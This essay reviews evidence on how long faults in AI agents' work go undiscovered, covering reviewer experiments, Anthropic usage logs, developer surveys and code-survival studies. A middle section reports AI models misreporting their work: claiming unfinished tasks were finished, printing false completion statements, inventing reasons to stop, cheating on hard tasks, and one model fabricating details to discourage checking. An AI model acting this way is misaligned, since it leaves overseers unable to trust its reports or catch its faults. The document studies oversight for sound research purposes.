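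The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong results with each interface, a false acceptance rate of 46%. With only 24 cases, that is compatible with a true rate of about 28% to 65%. The new interface's small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct results.

People using the ordinary interface who missed a fault spent 252 seconds checking, nearly as long as those who caught one, so carelessness doesn't explain most of the misses. They often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, when the fault was elsewhere.

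The catch rate outside the experiment may well be lower, because many participants redid the task themselves in the browser. Several said they wanted an easier way to check because they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. People make mistakes even when looking for ordinary facts in an agent's record. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a trial in which eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. Although nothing had been hidden from them, they got 80% right with a comparison interface and 93% with one built for the purpose.

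### How well people judge their own work with AI

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Among those who accepted a wrong result, average confidence was 3.6 with the ordinary interface and 4.8 with the new one. This was the largest effect in the study, at 0.85 standard deviations, although the interval around that estimate runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The researchers suspect that part of the cause was the green check marks the new interface displayed beside requirements the agent claimed to have met, including some it hadn't. If confident people are less likely to look at the work again, such an interface could help them find some faults sooner but delay the discovery of any they miss at first. The study didn't follow participants long enough to test this.

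Experienced programmers in a METR trial also misjudged how AI affected their speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

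That slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools. METR (2026) began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before now worked 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new recruits worked 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refuse to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these figures.

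It's unclear whether programmers still overestimate the benefit of AI. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by that March. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects that they had the result of its 2025 trial in mind. These studies didn't count missed faults, but the 2025 trial shows that competent people can be wrong by nearly 40 percentage points about how AI affected their speed, so their assurances that they checked AI work properly deserve similar caution.

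### Attention while the agent works

Some supervisors watch an agent as it works, or approve its actions one at a time. They should discover a fault almost immediately if they recognize the evidence, which appears when the fault occurs or even before.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether people would approve agent actions that went beyond what the task required. Participants saw many of these actions in permission prompts. They approved 40% of those in one condition, 46% in another, and 67% in a condition where they had first written their own rules for the agent. Altogether they approved 371 of 745, or about half, so showing people an objectionable action doesn't guarantee that they will object. The comparison between conditions is exploratory, and the 67% figure covers only the actions that people's own rules had sent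 to a prompt, so it doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. Some participants may also have approved an action because they understood the request and thought it harmless, not because they failed to notice a problem.

Telling reviewers that work came from an AI may not help much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked software engineers' eye movements as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by a language model. The engineers looked at the labelled code for longer but didn't review it more thoroughly.

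Older research examined how people's attention changes when a machine does most of the monitoring. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine failed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

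After about twenty minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability changed. This suggests that people may relax because a system has become predictable, even if it isn't especially reliable, though the result is often retold as a finding that people stop watching a reliable machine.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. Having only one task matters here because people use agents to free themselves for other work. Eight of the twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to leave the agent running while they did other work, and METR found that some developers were already running several agents at once.

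The comparison is limited because a simulated cockpit shows a failure on the screen immediately, while a skipped batch of billing records may not show up anywhere. The experiment also lasted only two hours, so it can't show how attention changes over months of good results from the same agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes a more recent study of four software engineers, who became less mentally engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant produced. With only four participants, the study is a reason to run an experiment but is weak evidence on its own.

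### From catch rates to delays

Converting these catch rates into delays with the single-fault model requires an assumption about what happens after the review. Suppose a team reviews each program once, on the first day, and ordinary use exposes any remaining fault after 200 days on average. The mean delay is the false acceptance rate multiplied by 200 days. Using Wen and colleagues' programming figures, it would be 59 days before the training and 96 days after. The 200-day figure is invented, and it affects the delays more than anything the experiment measured. If use exposed the fault in two days on average, both delays would be under a day.

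The browser study also has no detection times for the wrong results that participants missed. With each interface, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results, in about four or five minutes, and the session ended before they caught the other 11. Outside the laboratory, a person might reopen the work the next morning and see the error at once, or might never look at it again.

Some differences between laboratory and ordinary checking also make errors easier to catch in the laboratory, while others make them harder to catch. Participants knew they were supposed to judge the work, and in the browser study half the results were wrong. An employee whose agent fails once in fifty jobs has less reason to be suspicious. But she may have a week instead of five minutes, colleagues to ask, and a better idea of what the answer should look like. These experiments don't show which differences matter more.

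These experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of length, because none varied the length of the task while holding the kind of fault constant. Nor did any compare novices with specialists on the same work. The likely effect of length depends on how much time the reviewer spends. Suppose an agent's record takes 20 minutes to read, and a reviewer reads a random five minutes of it. If she recognizes the fault 80% of the time when she reaches the right passage, her chance of catching it is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. If the record is four times as long, her chance drops to 5% if she still reads for five minutes, but stays at 20% if she reads for 20 minutes.

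In this calculation, length lowers the catch rate only when checking time doesn't grow in proportion. Real reviewers don't read at random, so they may do better by going straight to the risky parts, or worse because some faults in long work show only when someone compares distant passages.

An experiment could separate the effect of task length from the effect of how hard the work is to check. Researchers would choose agent tasks that would take a skilled person 15 minutes, two hours or eight hours. They would plant the same kind of fault, such as a skipped step that the agent reports as finished, in some of the outputs and leave the others sound so that they could count false alarms. At each length, only half of the tasks would come with a quick, reliable test that exposes the fault.

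The researchers would assign novices and specialists at random. Some reviewers would get ten minutes regardless of the task's length, and others would get time in proportion to it. Each reviewer would have to identify the actual fault, since rejecting the work on a lucky guess shouldn't count as discovery. Another group could work with an AI critic, as in some existing experiments. The researchers would then let people use the outputs in a safe copy of a real workplace for 90 days and record when anyone noticed faults the reviewers had missed.

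This experiment would need far more people than the browser study. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 60% from one of 40%, researchers need about 97 reviews of faulty work in each group. That is roughly 580 reviews for the six combinations of length and test, and more if they also divide the reviewers by expertise or time. They should report the share of faults found within ten minutes, a day and 30 days.

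If people take longer to find faults in the eight-hour tasks even with the quick test, the length of the tasks is itself delaying discovery. If they take longer only without the test, the delay is due to the difficulty of checking.

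## How people supervise agents in practice

The experiments measured how many faults people catch when asked to review an agent's work. Discovery also depends on how often anybody reviews the work at all, which is *r* in the single-fault model. The experiments can't measure this rate, because participants review whatever the experimenter gives them. Evidence about ordinary use comes from company logs, developer surveys and individual users' accounts.

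### Anthropic's usage logs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest came from the public API, which thousands of customers use to build Claude into their own software. The researchers sampled 998,481 API tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, but couldn't reliably link them into sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude classify them and tested this method on internal data where they could.

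In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand ran for more than about 25 minutes. By early January, one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, though that threshold then fell somewhat as new users arrived. A 45-minute turn takes as long as 60 median ones, so long turns make up a larger share of the agent's working time than of its turns.

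The increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that users gave the agent more ambitious jobs as they came to trust it, and that the product was also improving. If trust is part of the cause, people can leave agents alone for longer even when the model hasn't changed. This doesn't necessarily mean that faults are found later, since someone who reads the result carefully at the end may still find a fault within the hour.

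Supervision also varied with users' experience and with the complexity of the task:

| Measure | Newer users or simple tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |
| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (such as editing a line of code) | 67% (such as writing a compiler) |

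Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic interprets the first two rows to mean that experienced users stop approving every step in advance and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. If they had stopped watching, they would interrupt less often, but they interrupt more often.

Users may not lose much by giving up approvals. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but participants in the permission experiment described earlier also approved about half of the actions that went beyond the task. The programmer Simon Willison argues that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click OK every few steps won't make agents safe.

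### Whether people are seeing less

The same logs could also mean that experienced users see less of what the agent does. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention during that turn, but in the other 91% of turns the user may or may not have been watching. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users can notice these things as the agent works, but if it silently skips a batch of billing records, they see nothing that would prompt them to interrupt.

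The rise from 5% to 9% has other possible causes. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction however attentive the user is. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. The averages also don't show whether the people who approve everything automatically are the same people who interrupt.

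Anthropic's own employees, by contrast, intervened less over time. Their average fell from 5.4 interventions per session in August to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The simplest explanation is that a better agent needed less help, though growing trust may also have contributed.

The study's figures on task complexity are its closest thing to a test of premise 2, that people check less when checking takes more effort. The share of actions with no human involvement rises from 13% on the simplest tasks to 33% on complex ones. Both figures are probably underestimates, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none but rarely missed it. Anthropic's explanations for the rise are that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

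However, these figures cover only supervision during the work, so Anthropic would have no record if a customer's staff reviewed everything afterwards. The logs support the claim that people approve fewer individual steps on complex tasks, but they don't establish whether people check the finished result less. The two readings are also compatible, since an experienced user may be better at stopping an agent that is visibly going wrong and still miss more hidden faults than a beginner who reads each step.

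Agents sometimes give people a chance to check their work by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent is unsure about the part it got wrong, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

Nearly half of the API tool calls were for software engineering, where people can run and compare versions of the product before release. Anthropic expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking an agent's work requires the same expertise as doing it. In law, medicine and finance, the effort of checking could slow trust and therefore adoption. That would count against premise 4, because people would be withholding from agents the work in which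 faults could go unnoticed longest. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms to delegate this work anyway, and these logs are too concentrated in software to show whether they are right.

### What developers say about trust and checking

Surveys cover more products than one company's logs, but they rely on self-reports. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its annual survey of programmers. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) reports that nearly half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could verify its work, while only 6.6% said they trusted it with important decisions. When evaluating code or technical answers from an AI, 78.7% said it was important or very important to see sources.

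Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says in TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* that developers' skepticism "now acts as a critical safeguard". His company sells verified technical knowledge to firms that build or use AI, so it benefits if customers believe that sources matter. Developers may still be sincere about their skepticism, but it protects anyone only when it leads to checking. A programmer can truthfully say that she trusts AI when she can verify its work, and still accept a thousand lines of its code without verifying any of them.

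Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* is more directly about checking. Over 1,100 developers responded, and Sonar concludes that faster code generation hasn't brought the large productivity gains many expected because verification has become the bottleneck. Sonar sells tools that check code, so this is the conclusion that would help it most, but it is consistent with the theory and with the slowdown that METR measured in early 2025.

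The surveys are more useful for estimating how much AI output people have to check. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) summarizes a survey of 7,258 web developers, whose average estimate of the share of their code that AI generates doubled from 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. If they produce the same amount of code overall and spend the same number of hours checking the AI-generated part, they now spend half as much time checking each line of it. They may have moved hours from writing to checking, but we can't tell from the survey's averages.

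Estimates of how many developers use AI tools depend on whom a survey reaches and how it phrases the question. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. According to ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地* (2026), 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% did so daily. In Stack Overflow's survey, only 65.9% used AI assistants or agents at all. Stack Overflow's respondents aren't a random sample, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* notes that the survey's question about AI use changed in 2026, which makes comparisons with earlier years doubtful.

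People's attitudes toward supervising agents are much better documented than their behavior. Records of which code changes people review, and which they later undo, are a better guide than attitudes to how long faults last.

### Greenblatt's account of working with Claude

In Redwood Research's April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization, describes his own experience working with Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He found that they oversold their results, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that weren't ordinary software engineering and that no program could easily check. He often thought he was making good progress and only later realized that the work had gone much less well.

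Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to run asynchronously, so that the program could be interrupted at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and it added no interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Greenblatt discovered the problem when a quick spot check showed that things didn't work. When he asked the model whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

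At other times he discovered problems when he used the models' work. One model setting up new machines ran a script, got error messages and still reported that the job was done. He noticed when he tried to work on the machines. Another time, he had a model merge the solutions several agents had produced while working on the same problem in parallel, and describe the differences. One solution scored well only because it cheated. He spent time combining and tuning the solutions before he realized this, although, like the engineer with the low record count, he already had enough information to work it out if he had read the summary closely.

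The successful checks took little effort. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered right away that it hadn't. Asking can therefore cut the delay in discovery to seconds, while a user who accepts the model's summary may not find out until something breaks. In these cases, the delay depends less on the length of the work than on whether the user has any reason to be suspicious, and a confident summary gives them less reason.

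Automating that question was harder. Greenblatt made the agent go through a checklist before stopping and let it exit only after it printed a statement that it had completed everything. The agent sometimes printed the statement when it was false. It also invented reasons to stop, such as nonexistent time limits.

He had more success using a second AI as a reviewer, which usually assessed straightforward cases reasonably well. But the reviewers often accepted the first model's write-up, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating it contained, and they missed much more when he didn't tell them what to look for. Their ratings also did not always reflect real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better while accomplishing less. Where the problems were worst, a combination of prompts and reviewers that he had tailored himself resolved roughly 80%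 of one problem and 50% of a related one.

Greenblatt gives models unusually hard tasks and often leaves them to run for a long time under the direction of another agent. He expects much less trouble when people work closely with a model on typical software. He also says it isn't always clear whether a model misbehaved or just wasn't capable enough, and that he is guessing about motives. His comparison of the two models is weak because his own work changed around the time Opus 4.6 came out. He gives no dates, so "later" could mean an hour or a week. The post is good evidence that an expert who is looking for faults can still discover them late, but we can't use it to estimate an average delay.

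### The replies and the forecasts

Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that this behavior will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will be virtually eliminated. Both forecasts are for tasks that are as hard for the models of 2027 as his tasks were for those of early 2026. He thinks similar misbehavior will very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and a quick look from a person doesn't help much.

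He expects the versions that are easier to notice and measure to improve first, because customers complain about them. As in the earlier example of the ten faults, this could raise the average delay before a fault is discovered, even as faults become rarer.

In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI lab employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" accepted much of the account, which raised the employee's estimate of how misaligned these models are. But the employee finds this kind of misalignment less frightening than what many people had feared, because it comes from learned habits rather than strategy, so it is easier to detect and measure. Current models generally admit mistakes when asked directly, and the employee doesn't think they take strategic steps to hide them.

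Greenblatt mostly agreed, though he wasn't confident that anyone would know if models covered up their mistakes at a very low rate. This is hard to resolve because undiscovered cover-ups are missing from the data.

Another commenter agreed with the employee that models aren't now working covertly against their developers, and wanted research to focus on making sure people find out if that changes. The commenter also thought developers were making progress on more ordinary faults, but more slowly than companies were deploying models where mistakes are more serious. Greenblatt doubts that anyone can make sure covert work by models would be discovered. He guesses that if models are working against their developers in this way by the time they can fully automate AI research, there is only a 50% chance of what he would regard as "smoking gun" evidence.

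Another objection was that honest errors may be the worst problem. If developers train models to stop overselling their work but the models still can't reliably solve the hardest problems, the models may produce wrong solutions that look right both to people and to the models themselves. Asking a model directly about such an error wouldn't reveal it, because the model wouldn't have detected it.

One reader observed that much work is only "hard to check now". A strategy memo, for example, is difficult to judge on the day but much easier six months later, when its predictions have come true or failed. Problems with the memo can therefore be discovered, but only after that delay. The same reader doubted that even two years would be enough to tell whether a research agenda in AI alignment was any good.

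There are few reports on later models. Opus 4.7 came out within days of the post, and one commenter found that it improved on some of the behaviors, especially doing only part of a task. At least a month before the post, the commenter had also heard from a supplier of training environments that Anthropic had set new rules to prevent some of these behaviors. This fits the 70% forecast, but it is one person's early impression and doesn't show how the model behaves on tasks at the limit of its abilities.

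Greenblatt hadn't used Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, but guessed from Anthropic's published reports that it was somewhat better behaved overall. He noted that on impossible tasks it still cheated about 20% of the time after being clearly told not to, much like earlier models.

Another commenter cited a case from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7 in which Mythos Preview had never started a subtask. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model made up technical details and said checking on the work would delay it further. The laboratory employee replied that the cases in that part of the report came from various versions of the model, not necessarily the final one, and believed that the final version no longer concealed its mistakes. If a released model behaved this way, users could no longer rely on asking it whether it had finished, and its answer could even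 delay discovery of the problem.

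## How long faults survive in software

Greenblatt described faults that he found late, but he couldn't say how late. Delays are easier to measure in software because programmers store code in repositories, which record the date of every saved change, called a commit. If researchers can match a repair to the commit that caused the fault, the time between the two is the fault's lifetime. This is the closest thing to a direct measure of how long a fault takes to discover.

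A lifetime also includes the time spent writing the repair, but for security flaws that part is fairly short. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) reports a median of 34 days to create a patch, and *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study in which flaws in JavaScript packages took an average of 11 days to fix. The flaws often last for years, so most of a typical lifetime passes before anyone knows about the problem.

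### Tracing a fix to the change that caused it

Researchers usually estimate how long a fault survived with the SZZ algorithm. It starts from a commit that fixed a known bug and lists the lines that the fix changed or deleted. It then uses the git blame command to find the commit that last changed each of those lines before the fix. If a fix on 1 March replaces a line written the previous 1 June, the fault's estimated lifetime is nine months.

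*Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) notes that the SZZ algorithm can mistake a formatting change for the cause of a fault if it was the last change to the line. This makes the fault's lifetime look too short. The lifetime looks too long if the line was harmless when written and became faulty only when another part of the program changed. Some fixes only add a missing check, which leaves no old line to trace.

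Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, collect error rates from earlier research. Tracing by line identifies the right commit in 75% to 91% of cases. SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes changes depending on which program is used to compare two versions of a file. Researchers also have to identify bug fixes, and in one widely cited study, 36% of the commits that a keyword search labelled as fixes were something else.

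Security flaws are especially hard to trace to the commits that introduced them. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports that SZZ-style tools struggle with this, and that AI agents do better but don't fully solve the problem. The average lifetime of hundreds of flaws can still be informative, but the estimated introduction date of any single flaw may be badly wrong.

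### The human baseline

Silent faults lasted for years in software that people wrote without AI. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) used SZZ to estimate when 549 patched vulnerabilities in Android were introduced. These dates are uncertain, so the paper gives minimum and maximum lifetimes, which averaged 883 and 1,350 days.

Other estimates vary widely. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites a study of open-source JavaScript projects by Bandara and colleagues, who found that flaws lasted 511 days on average. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, estimated an average of about four years in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), nearly three times as long. Part of the difference comes from the methods. GitHub counts from the earliest version that might contain the flaw, and it acknowledges that this probably makes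 its figure too long.

Some published lifetimes measure something other than the time to discovery. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of encryption libraries, separates the time until someone notices a flaw from the time during which attackers can exploit it, which runs until users install the patch. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) finds that vulnerabilities are persisting longer, but it measures how long maintainers take to resolve a flaw after somebody reports it, so its finding doesn't imply slower discovery.

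The minimum lifetimes of the Android flaws also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 790 days. The single-fault model assumes a constant daily chance of discovery, which would make the standard deviation equal to the mean of 883 days, so the model is a tolerable approximation. It implies that people would find and repair about 1.6% of such flaws within 14 days, 3% within 30 days, 16% within five months and 34% within a year. These shares are probably too high, because the study could include only flaws that somebody had already patched. Most studies of AI-written code follow it for between a week and a year.

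### Whether AI-written lines last longer

A change to a line of code is easier to date than a fault, so several studies measure how long AI-written lines last before anyone changes them. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), an earlier study by the same team, followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects. The lines came from 2,794 merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted. About half came from AI agents and half from people.

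The team identified the agents' work by traces such as a bot account, a branch name or a line naming an AI as co-author. In a sample of 325 pull requests attributed to agents, they confirmed that the agent had made substantive changes in 88.9%, while people had made all the substantive changes in 6.2%.

By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the humans' lines, counting each pull request equally. Within the same project, an agent's line was 17% less likely than a human's to change at any given moment (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). The rates did not differ in the first two weeks, but after 90 days the agents' lines were 35% less likely to change.

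Code can go unchanged because it works or because nobody has found what is wrong with it. The team reasoned that if agents' defects surfaced later, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the commits that changed agents' code. The shares were close, at 35.6% for agents and 32.5% for people, and the team saw no sign of late-surfacing defects within its observation period. But this test includes only faults fixed before the end of 2025, so a line with a security flaw that people will find in 2028 counts as having survived.

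The answer also depends on how researchers analyze the data. In their later paper, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same code. When they treated every line as independent, lines written by Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks with little supervision, changed sooner than human ones in 15 of 22 versions comparing different projects. But one commit often changes hundreds of lines in a project, so those lines aren't separate pieces of evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, a difference remained in only 3 of the 22 versions, which is no more than chance would produce. The result for more closely supervised agents, mainly GitHub Copilot, varied less across versions, and their lines rarely appeared to change sooner than human ones.

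*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) also compared code within projects. According to Rahman and colleagues, it found no significant difference in how soon lines changed overall, but bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. When Rahman and colleagues repeated that design on their own data, the result for bug fixes depended on how they sorted commits by purpose.

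*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days. The odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects (interval from 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. A higher rate of early fixes means that agent code has more faults or that people find its faults sooner. Neither would be evidence that faults take longer to find, but a 30-day study can't show what happens to the faults that remain.

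### Problems still in the code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems instead of lines of code. It covered about 302,600 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 repositories, again identified by explicit traces in the records. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 attributions and confirmed all 99 that they could still examine. The team ran static analysis, which checks code for known kinds of problem without running it, on the files before and after each commit. They attributed a problem to the AI if it appeared only afterwards, on a line that the commit had changed.

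They could follow 464,900 of these problems to the latest version of the code, and 22.7% were still there.

| Time since the AI introduced the problem | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |

The share of problems that remain is about the same for those under three months old and those over nine months old. If projects removed problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest ones would remain. The most likely explanation is that most of the problems that disappear do so within weeks, while the rest can stay for a long time. This is only a rough inference, because the age groups come from different mixes of projects and tools.

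These figures don't measure discovery directly. A problem can disappear because someone rewrote the file for another reason, or remain because the maintainers know about it and don't care. Many probably don't care, since 89.3% of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. Liu and colleagues didn't run the same analysis on human commits, so it isn't clear whether 22.7% is high.

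Their individual cases are more useful for comparing visible and silent faults:

| Fault in AI-written code | Visible effect | Time until repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unused variable | Warning from a code checker | 1 day |
| Code that ignores every error when loading a file | None | A few hours |
| Constant that the AI never defined | A test script crashes | Just over 3 weeks |
| Variable that the AI never defined | One function crashes when someone uses it | 42 days |
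| Database query that an attacker could alter | None until an attack | Several weeks |
| Web request with no time limit | Program may hang if the other server doesn't reply | Unrepaired after more than a year |

Liu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't calculate average delays from them. But as they show, a fault that crashes the program isn't always discovered quickly. The undefined variable lasted 42 days, perhaps because few people used that function. The code that ignored errors gave no sign of failing, yet a maintainer repaired it within hours. A failed build should be discovered much faster than any of these faults, because it stops everyone from producing a working version of the program.

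### Security flaws that researchers traced to AI

Security flaws are the best-documented silent faults. Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab keeps a public list of those in AI-written code, the *Vibe Security Radar*. The lab traces published vulnerabilities through git blame to the original commit and looks for more than 15 kinds of evidence that an AI tool wrote it, according to AppSec Labs' *ai wrote the code the cve is still yours*. By 24 March 2026, the lab had identified 78 cases from the period since May 2025, 43 of them high or critical severity.

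The lab had scanned 46,831 security advisories to find these cases, but only 24% came with a fix, and without a fix the lab has no repaired line to trace. Many projects also remove the evidence of AI use. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the lab, said the total is a lower bound. He gave the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. The lab could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them.

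Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count of published flaws traced to AI-written code rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The rise could come from more AI-written code, more people searching for flaws or better tracing. The counts can't show whether discovery is getting slower, because they record when each flaw was published but not when an AI wrote it.

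Agents can also spread flaws already in a project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave agents 96 tasks that involved adding an application to a repository that already contained others. When researchers asked the agents to explain the choices that made their code vulnerable, the agents attributed those choices to existing code in 76.5% of cases and recognized the vulnerability in 69.9%. As with Greenblatt's unfinished tasks, asking the agent directly could often have exposed the fault.

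Most agent changes don't seem to affect security. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agent pull requests that drew no comments and found that 98.53% left the number of detected vulnerabilities unchanged. Still, one flaw in a hundred changes is a lot for a project that accepts thousands.

### How much time people spend on review

Agents' changes often get through review quickly in open-source projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that they had a shorter median time to merge than human changes in every month it covered. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also finds that agents' changes merged faster on average, but four of the five agents studied received more comments than people did. It suggests that the fastest agent, OpenAI's Codex, may have had simpler tasks.

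People sometimes merge agents' changes with little sign of any review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which agents tried to make programs run faster. In 306 cases, the person running the agent also merged its work. They merged 209 of these within an hour, and 97% of those merges contained no text written by a human. One project owner accepted a 19-line change after four minutes.

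The evidence on trends in code review is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that the share of agent changes merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human changes. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organizations that develop AI, finds that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers at these organizations were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other code. More changes may now get some review, but with less attention to each line.

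Time to merge is a poor measure of that attention because a change can wait three days and then be reviewed for only a minute. A case study of one company comes closer to showing what reviewers did.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

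The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes. The share of pull requests that received human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

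The usual warning signs didn't appear. Developers merged 85% of their pull requests by the end, compared with 91% before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The researchers also checked whether developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository after merging an AI-authored change. A fix was 5.3 percentage points more likely within seven days, but a new feature was also 4.8 points more likely, because developers who used AI were busier. The difference between fixes and features was 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after 14, and neither was statistically significant.

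Quality may have held up, either because the AI-authored changes were as good as the human ones or because automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. This is credible for faults that people notice quickly. If AI-written code had regularly caused outages, developers would have reversed more of it during the ten months they had.

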